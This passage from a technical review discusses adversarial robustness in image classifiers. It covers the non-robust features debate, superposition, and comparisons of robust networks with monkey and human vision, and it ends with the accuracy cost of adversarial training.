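Another experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, used PGD to find a perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the label to match. The $\ell_2$ radius was again 0.5, so an image labelled "deer" could still look like a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with the correct labels.

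The new network's accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% when each class's target was the next class on the list, so that the target for every cat was "deer". Random guessing would give 10%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, with a radius of 3, the corresponding accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The version with fixed targets is the better test because everything a person can see in a cat picture then predicts "deer", so a network that relied on visible features would label real cats as deer. The new network gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of test images. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% and the correct one for 5.8%.

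The experiment also suggests why an adversarial example for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. Those that learned most from these images were the easiest to fool with adversarial examples from the original network, presumably because they rely on similar non-robust features.

### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but moving each image by 0.1 toward its new label creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from this correlation and classify real cats and dogs correctly. Goh trained on the random-target images using only ten robust linear features and reached 23.5% accuracy. The same features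 gave 6.8% with fixed targets, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the fixed-target result.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a gap in the definition of such features. According to the reply by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, he showed that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can meet the definition, even though the adversary would flip only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues answer that if the network had relied on such sums, training it on the fixed-target images would have made it fail on the real test set, which it did not. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

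A more serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fool a network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained for the same task. His attack looks for the perturbed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\ell(f;x',t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(f_i;x',y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the correct one. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, these examples fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. The table shows how often the newly trained networks gave each label, in percent.

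| Source of the perturbations | Radius | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, non-transferable | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
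| Nakkiran, non-transferable | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

A network learns almost nothing about the real classes from the non-transferable examples. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws in a single network rather than predictive patterns in the data. The table also shows that networks don't always prefer non-robust features when these conflict with robust ones, since the shifted label was more common with ordinary PGD at 8/255.

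Nakkiran produced a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations even with data that had no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands perturbations of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a deep network that had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01.

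Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings and said they had not claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They argue that fixing flaws in networks will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also use non-robust features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit flaws of one network and how often they change features that several networks share. They compared the average prediction of four other networks before and after each perturbation. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks of size 3/255 scored below 0.1, but only 0.2% of those of size 8/255 did. Small attacks thus often exploit flaws of one network, while larger ones nearly always change shared features.

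The smallest perturbation that changed these shared features averaged 0.013 (about 3 brightness levels) for ordinary networks and 0.051 (about 13 levels) for adversarially trained ones. This is direct evidence that adversarial training changes the features themselves. For comparison, Crawford and colleagues trained networks against small changes to their weights instead of their inputs, which reduced the number of network-specific flaws but left the average smallest perturbation at 0.013.

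It is also unclear whether non-robust features contain information about anything besides the labels. Li and colleagues trained networks on filtered images by three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' representations. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images. Across these methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio for CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a small version of ImageNet, the ratios were 0.67 and 0.13. These results don't contradict the experiments with wrong labels, which concern supervised classification, but they suggest that non-robust features are shortcuts for that task, while robust features carry information that is useful more widely.

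### Gradients, inverted images and transfer

The gradient of a network's output with respect to the image shows which pixels matter most for the decision. It usually looks like noise for ordinary networks, but Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed that it often traces the outline and parts of the object for robust networks.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two normally distributed classes and an $\ell_2$ adversary. Kumano's two-feature example shows the effect in a linear classifier, whose gradient points along its weights. The class averages differ along the direction (1, 0.2), and the weights were (1, 20) after ordinary training and about (0.5, 0.2) after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore reduced the angle between the gradient and the class difference from about 76 degrees to about 10. It did so in a classifier with two weights and no concept of an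 object, so a gradient that looks like an object is weak evidence that a deep network has such a concept.

Inverting a representation shows in more detail what a network uses. In another 2019 paper, Logan Engstrom and colleagues altered an image until its activations in a robust network matched those of a target image, and found that it came to look like the target. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples from two architectures trained on ImageNet. With ordinary training, the inverted image still looks like its starting point even though the network represents it much like the target. With adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 (about two brightness levels per value for a photograph of the usual size), recognizable parts of the target appear. One target was a fish against a dark background, and the inverted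 images contained its fins and texture but not the background.

The same property lets a classifier generate images. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradient steps that raise a robust network's score for a class can turn a rough starting image into a recognizable member of that class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients in a related way to correct the output of an image generator. In one version of the method, a classifier learns to distinguish partly generated images from ones made by running the generator backwards from real photographs. Adversarial training helps keep the classifier's gradients stable and meaningful.

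Robust layers also seem to help with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Engstrom and colleagues measured a layer's robustness by dividing the largest change that a small perturbation causes in its activations by the typical distance between the activations of two images. Layers with low ratios, meaning more robust ones, worked better, including early layers of networks with only ordinary training. This suggests that style transfer depends more on the robustness of individual layers than on that of the final prediction, although the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

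Adversarial training also shifts networks from texture towards shape. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu reported in 2019 that robust networks did better than ordinary ones on images with altered textures, but worse on images cut into shuffled tiles, which keep the texture but destroy the overall shape. The same year, Dong Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network can reach about 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine detail alone, in pictures that look uniformly grey to people. Adversarial training made networks less sensitive to changes in this detail but more sensitive to broad, smooth changes, and accuracy on foggy images fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

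In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether robust features are useful for new tasks. They trained ImageNet networks at $\ell_2$ radii of up to 5 and adapted them to other image collections. The robust networks were often more accurate on the new tasks than ordinary ones, though less accurate on ImageNet. This result agrees with those of Li and colleagues and, unlike the evidence from the pictures, does not depend on whether people can recognize the features.

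### Do robust networks converge?

In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks with different architectures had very similar representations. They proposed that separately trained robust networks might end up alike because robustness removes most of the patterns a network could use. If they are right, studying one robust network would reveal how the others work.

Klabunde and colleagues re-tested the claim in October 2025 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared networks trained at the same $\ell_2$ radius, using radii of up to 1 for CIFAR-10 and up to 3 for the other datasets. Jones and colleagues had used one similarity measure, based on correlations between two networks' activations for the same images. Klabunde and colleagues added three others, including one based on whether the networks place the same images close together.

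On the full ImageNet dataset, all four measures rose with robustness. On the other two datasets, only the measure based on neighbouring images had a significant relationship with robustness. As robustness increased, pairs of networks chose the same class for a smaller share of ordinary photographs.

Two networks can represent images in the same way and still classify them differently. For example, if both reduce each picture to the same number between 0 and 1, but one labels it "dog" above 0.45 and the other above 0.55, their predictions differ for every picture between those thresholds. Klabunde and colleagues traced such differences to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

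Inverted images gave stronger support for convergence. An image inverted through network A should contain the features A uses and few others, so a network B that relies on different features should respond to it differently. More robust networks agreed more on such images, and their representations were also more similar on all three datasets. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more of the same features, though they are far from interchangeable.

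### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, however, a network can represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the other features add

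$$\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

to the apparent strength of feature $j$.

Suppose each feature's overlap with the target feature is 0.1 and the network ignores any apparent strength below 0.3. In an ordinary image, three other features with a strength of 0.5 add 0.15 to the target's apparent strength, which has no effect. An adversary that raises eighty features by 0.05 each adds 0.4, and the network responds to a feature that isn't there. The perturbation looks like noise because the eighty features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. A linear classifier with many small weights is vulnerable in the same way, because an adversary can make many tiny contributions add up.

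Gorton and Lewis tested this in small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Models with rarer features packed more of them into each dimension and were generally more vulnerable to perturbations of 10% of the input's length, but vulnerability dropped when features shared a dimension in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The robust models were often more robust than this number alone would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

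For real networks, the evidence is less direct because nobody knows the true list of features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, on ResNet18 image classifiers with $\ell_2$ training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard information. Activations that vary in fewer directions are easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

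The superposition account predicts that robust networks represent fewer features or arrange them with less interference. This would make individual neurons easier to interpret but also reduce the network's capacity, which could contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. The account is compatible with the experiments on wrong labels, since another network could learn something about useful features from a perturbation that activates many of them. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they have not shown that reducing it in one would improve robustness.

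### Recognizable features and causal models

Fewer, clearer features would make a network easier to understand, but they wouldn't amount to a causal model of the world. If a robust network relied on the lake in the Waterbirds pictures, the lake could appear in its gradients and inverted images, and other robust networks could use it too. None of this would show whether the network represents the fact that replacing the lake with a forest doesn't change the bird's species.

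The experiments on image classifiers measure how much perturbation a feature withstands, whether people recognize it, whether it helps with other tasks, and how much it overlaps with other features. These measurements don't settle whether a classifier has learned causal relations, and neither does agreement between networks. Two classifiers can agree because they learned the same shortcut, whereas two agents that met Richens and Everitt's premise in the same environment would have to encode the same causal relations.

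Researchers could test whether a network has a causal model by changing one variable in a scene and checking whether the network's internal variables correctly predict the effects on the others. In the example of the diseased plants, a network could have separate, easily recognizable features for leaf damage and fungus and still predict the wrong infection rate after hail. Robust training might make such a test easier, because researchers must find a network's internal variables before they can examine the relations between them.

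## How robust networks compare with human and primate vision

Researchers often call robust networks "human-aligned" because people can recognize the patterns in their gradients and inverted images. Much of that evidence comes from the researchers' own impressions of the pictures. Experiments on volunteers and monkeys measure the resemblance more directly, and support some versions of the claim but contradict others.

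### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) resist small perturbations better than a network's units do, as might be expected if primate vision is more robust than any network. IT is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. The researchers recorded from 21 IT sites in one monkey, which saw each image for a tenth of a second.

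For each site $i$ with response $r_i$, they measured the largest change that a perturbation of limited $\ell_2$ length can cause, averaged over images, and divided it by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\bigl|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

The division makes neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, comparable with network units. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a brain, so Guo and colleagues fitted a robust network to the recorded responses, attacked the fitted network, showed the monkey the resulting images, and refitted the network with the new recordings. The perturbations affected the real neurons more strongly over the six days of the experiment. Because this search for perturbations is imperfect, it gives only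 a lower limit on the neurons' sensitivity.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two networks adversarially trained at a radius of 3. The sites responded even to perturbations of length 1, a smaller change than turning one black pixel white. When 50 online participants tried to detect these perturbations, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On average, a perturbation of length about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to an image from a category it normally ignores as to one from its preferred category.

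Guo and colleagues asked how vision can seem so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that this is a paradox only if a few neurons are enough to determine the category. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons. Moving only one neuron by 3 standard deviations shifts the average by just 0.03, while moving every neuron by 0.5 in the same direction shifts it by 0.5, even though each neuron looks stable. The monkey also had no recognition task, so the recordings can't show whether it ever mistook one object for another.

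*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compared models that predict brain responses from a network's features. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary images could differ greatly in stability. A barely visible perturbation pushed predictions based on a standard network to the extreme end of the response range, but changed predictions based on robust networks much less.

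### Perturbations that change what people report

Lonnqvist and colleagues called for more comparisons based on behaviour. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to attack ResNet50 networks. One network had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training at $\ell_2$ radii of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

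With a perturbation of length 30 from the network trained at radius 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the perturbation was designed to target a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a real picture from the target category did not work at this length, so the robust network's changes were unusually efficient. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

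People were still less sensitive than the networks. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a second, separately trained robust network.

The perturbations were also larger than readers might expect from the word "small". A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a full-size image, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels, ten times as much as one at the training radius of 3. Guo and colleagues cite 2020 work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues showing that an attacker with a budget above 20 can fool people simply by pasting in another object. Someone who answers "cat" after a network has drawn cat-like features onto a dog may be describing the picture correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robust networks and people respond to some of the same features, but weaker evidence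 that human vision has a hidden flaw.

Adversarial training may not be the only way to find such images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, combined classifiers with an image generator that kept the results looking like handwritten digits. They aimed for images halfway between two digits and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. Gaziv and colleagues relied on the robust network, rather than a generator, to keep their images natural.

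### Images that match a network's activations

A robustness test measures whether a network gives the same answer when an image changes in ways people don't notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the converse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*: whether people give the same answer when the network registers no change. They adjusted random noise until it matched a photograph's activations at a chosen layer of the network. They called the result a model metamer, after colours that look identical but are made of physically different light. In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories.

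People recognized metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks at close to chance, although the networks classified them like the original photographs. Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the first comparison were easier to recognize. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, and smoothing an ordinary network's metamers helped less than adversarial training. For every network, late-layer metamers remained less recognizable than photographs.

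Speech gave similar results. Listeners had to pick the word they heard from a list of 793, and they generally found metamers easier to understand when the network had been adversarially trained. The improvement was larger when the adversary perturbed the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the output of the ear, instead of the raw sound wave. The changes a network learns to ignore thus depend on the representation in which its uncertainty set is defined as well as on the set's size.

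More robust networks did not clearly have more recognizable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.6. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The variant that filters out fine detail before shrinking the image had much more recognizable metamers than VOneAlexNet, which starts with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex.

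This comparison may be unreliable, because VOne networks can mask their gradients. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) could not run AutoAttack on seven of these networks because of the masking, and they suspect that earlier tests overstated the networks' robustness.

Even with perfect measurements, a network could pass the perturbation test and fail the metamer test, or the reverse. A network that records only average brightness would hardly react to small perturbations, but its metamers could show anything. A network that copies every pixel has perfectly recognizable metamers, since only the original image matches, but small perturbations could still fool a classifier built on those pixels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an online experiment with people and states a similar conclusion in its title.

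Metamers from robust networks were also easier for other networks to recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some invariances specific to a single network. This fits Klabunde and colleagues' finding that robust networks share more of their features.

### Agreement on individual images

Robust networks could share features that primates lack. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 images of computer-rendered objects in eight classes. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in IT and V4, an earlier visual area.

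For each pair of classes, such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues looked for the direction in an observer's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which is high for an obvious car and near the middle for an ambiguous one. The decision variable correlation measures how similarly two observers order the images of a class. Two observers can both classify 90% of the images correctly and still have a correlation near zero if different cars are ambiguous for each.

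Noise lowers such correlations, so the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated

$$\rho=\frac{r_{\text{between}}}{r_{\text{within}}}.$$

The corrected correlation is the typical correlation between halves from different observers divided by the typical correlation between two halves from the same observer. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.5. The table gives the averages.

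| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more similar to one another but not to the monkeys. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70).

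These results count against the general claim that robust networks represent images as primates do. But the monkey baseline comes from only one pair of animals and falls to 0.41 for IT alone. The monkeys viewed the images without a task, so their decision variables are reconstructed rather than based on actual choices. Similar training procedures may also explain part of the agreement among the robust networks.

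### All the images that a network calls a cat

Recordings and behavioural tests use a limited number of images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, which they call the class's perceptual manifold:

$$M_c=\{x : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

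To sample this set, they started from random noise and took gradient steps that raised the probability of class $c$ until it passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their first measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

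Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction. A winding curve can have a high participation ratio even though it is one-dimensional, so they added a second measure based on neighbouring samples. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that a sample's second-nearest neighbour is more than $m$ times as far away as its nearest is $m^{-d}$. For $m=1.1$, this chance is 83% in two dimensions and 15% in twenty. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its large values are lower limits.

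The table gives typical values for one CIFAR-10 class, in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | About 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

On full-size ImageNet pictures, an ordinary network's image sets had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, while photographs had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension allowed ten distinguishable steps, a set with 20 dimensions would contain $10^{20}$ images and one with 250 would contain $10^{250}$.

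Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although the networks were not trained to reduce it. Most samples looked like noise. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples of horses, dogs and deer were recognizable, and these classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and none of its samples were recognizable.

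Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space lies close to every image. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ of the $D$ dimensions. If it is large enough, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6},$$

since two random values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. The formula gives 509 for 20 dimensions and 470 for 250. The simplified model therefore does little to explain why the most robust networks still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images, even though it suggests why ordinary networks are so vulnerable.

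The correlation across the 18 networks may also result partly from the method. Each search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. Ordinary networks need only a small change to get there, so their samples remain almost identical to the random noise they started from and, like noise, vary in every direction. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.9 threshold is stricter for them and may make their sets look smaller.

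This comparison used photographs to represent all the images that people would confidently assign to a class, and no people took part. People also recognize drawings, silhouettes and grainy pictures, so the set of images they would confidently classify is larger than the set of photographs. It is probably still far too small to include the noise that an ordinary network labels "cat".

### Straight paths through a video

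Human vision also has to follow objects as they move. In 2019, Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel values. A straighter path might make it easier to predict the next frame. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured whether networks straighten videos too. If $x_t$ is the representation of frame $t$ and $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$ is the change from the previous frame, the curvature at that point is the angle between successive changes:

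$$c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

Suppose a white dot crosses three black pixels, one per frame. The pixel values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the angle between the two frame-to-frame changes is 120 degrees. A feature that records the dot's position has the values 1, 2 and 3, so its path is straight.

Ordinary image classifiers made the videos' paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier produced straighter output paths than its ordinary counterpart, and most produced straighter paths than those in the pixels. One robust network also gave steadier predictions from frame to frame on videos unlike its training images. Networks designed to withstand image corruptions or small shifts did not straighten the paths in this way, so robustness in general cannot explain the effect.

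The effect did not extend to networks that divide each frame into regions or predict the next frame. Harrington and colleagues explain that straightness is not useful for these tasks because the correct output has to change in detail with every frame. They did not test people, so the comparison with human vision depends on the 2019 experiments. Straightness also describes a single observer's representation, so two observers can both have straight paths while representing different things.

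### Why the measures disagree

Hoak and colleagues tested whether more human-like networks are more robust. They measured the accuracy of 118 networks under AutoAttack and compared it with the networks' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks, which cover similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on vision tasks. Average scores on the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average behavioural scores explained about 7% for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under stronger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

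Some of the best predictors concerned texture and shape, including how often a network classifies an image by its shape when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. The largest perturbation was 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the ranking might change under stronger attacks.

Some disagreements come from the way a measure works. Earlier studies of human-like behaviour often used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two observers agree beyond what chance would produce. Applied to whether each answer is right or wrong, it cannot exceed

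$$\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

if the observers' accuracies differ by $d$. A network that is 30 percentage points less accurate than a person can reach at most 0.45, even if it finds the same images difficult. Qian and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why training on larger datasets made networks look more human-like in those studies, since it also raised their accuracy on the unusual images used there.

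Other disagreements would remain with perfect measurements. Suppose that a person and a network each give photographs of dogs a score for how dog-like they look:

$$\text{person}=s+1.5h, \qquad \text{network}=s+1.5g.$$

The features $s$, $h$ and $g$ vary independently across photographs, each with a variance of 1, and a small perturbation can change only $s$. An attack on the network therefore lowers both scores equally, as it would if the two observers were perfectly aligned. But across unaltered photographs, their scores have a correlation of 1/3.25, or about 0.31, close to the values that Qian and colleagues found between networks and monkeys. An image built to match the network's values of $s$ and $g$ can have any value of $h$, so the person may not recognize it as a dog.

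## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Adversarially trained networks respond to some of the patterns that people use, but they misclassify more unaltered photographs than ordinary networks do. They also need more training data and several times as much computation per training step. Researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

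In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even for a classifier with unlimited data. Their model resembles the one Tramèr and Boneh used to compare two kinds of attack. The labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$ are equally likely. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and each of the $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

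Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, and the adversary can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. A classifier that sums the weak features is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs but only 0.1% of the time under attack, because the adversary flips the sign of their means.

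Combining the features doesn't avoid the conflict. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to 1 while their weak features have the distribution that belongs to −1. For clean inputs with the label −1, this happens 5% of the time, when the strong feature is wrong. For attacked inputs with the label 1, it happens 95% of the time, because the adversary has disguised the weak features. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart. If it answers 1 for a share $s$ of these inputs, it gains $0.95s$ in robust accuracy and loses $0.05s$ in clean accuracy. It could also gain robust accuracy by answering against both kinds of feature when they agree, but that costs far more clean accuracy. Therefore

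$$\text{clean error}\;\ge\;\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\text{robust accuracy}.$$

A robust accuracy of 95% requires a clean error of at least 5%, and a clean error of 0.1% limits robust accuracy to at most 1.9%. Kumano proves that adversarial training can also lower the clean accuracy of his simplified transformers with unlimited data.

### Do photographs have this structure?

The conflict arises because the adversary can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. It would disappear if the classes were far enough apart. Suppose every image of one class is at least $2r$ from every image of the other, and the adversary can move an image by less than $r$. A perturbed image is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the other, so a classifier that picks the nearer class never makes a mistake.

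In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that in several standard image collections, even the closest images from different classes were more than twice the usual attack radius apart. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods rather than from the images themselves.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because distances between sampled images do not show where the unsampled images of each class lie. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' model would pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness certainly conflict in that model. With the numbers above, two random examples typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature, while the test requires a difference of only 0.12.

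Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that limited data can cause robust training to reduce accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Extra examples, even correctly labelled ones, can increase the error of a model that has too little data to determine all its weights. Suppose the quantity to predict equals the first of two features, and a linear model uses the smallest weights that fit its data. With no data, both weights are zero. After training on one perturbed example in which both features are 1 and the correct answer is 1, both weights are 0.5. If the features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 because the model now relies partly on the irrelevant second feature. With enough varied examples, the error would fall to zero.

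### The measured gap

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the gap between the two for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by accuracy under the most successful known attack. The table gives mean accuracies in percent and mean gaps in percentage points, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

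| Test | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar ordinary model | Ten most robust: gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

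The accuracy gap between a robust network and a similar ordinary one is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures. For about half of the robust networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Other people trained the ordinary networks, using different settings. Some robust networks also had millions of generated training images that the ordinary ones lacked, so the comparison may understate the loss of accuracy.

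Of the robust classifiers, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary model on the first CIFAR-10 test, trailing it by 4.3 points. It combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) combine weights instead of outputs in *Generalist++*. They train one copy of a network on clean images and another on perturbed ones, average their weights, and periodically restart both copies from the average. They report that this eases the trade-off considerably without making the final network larger.

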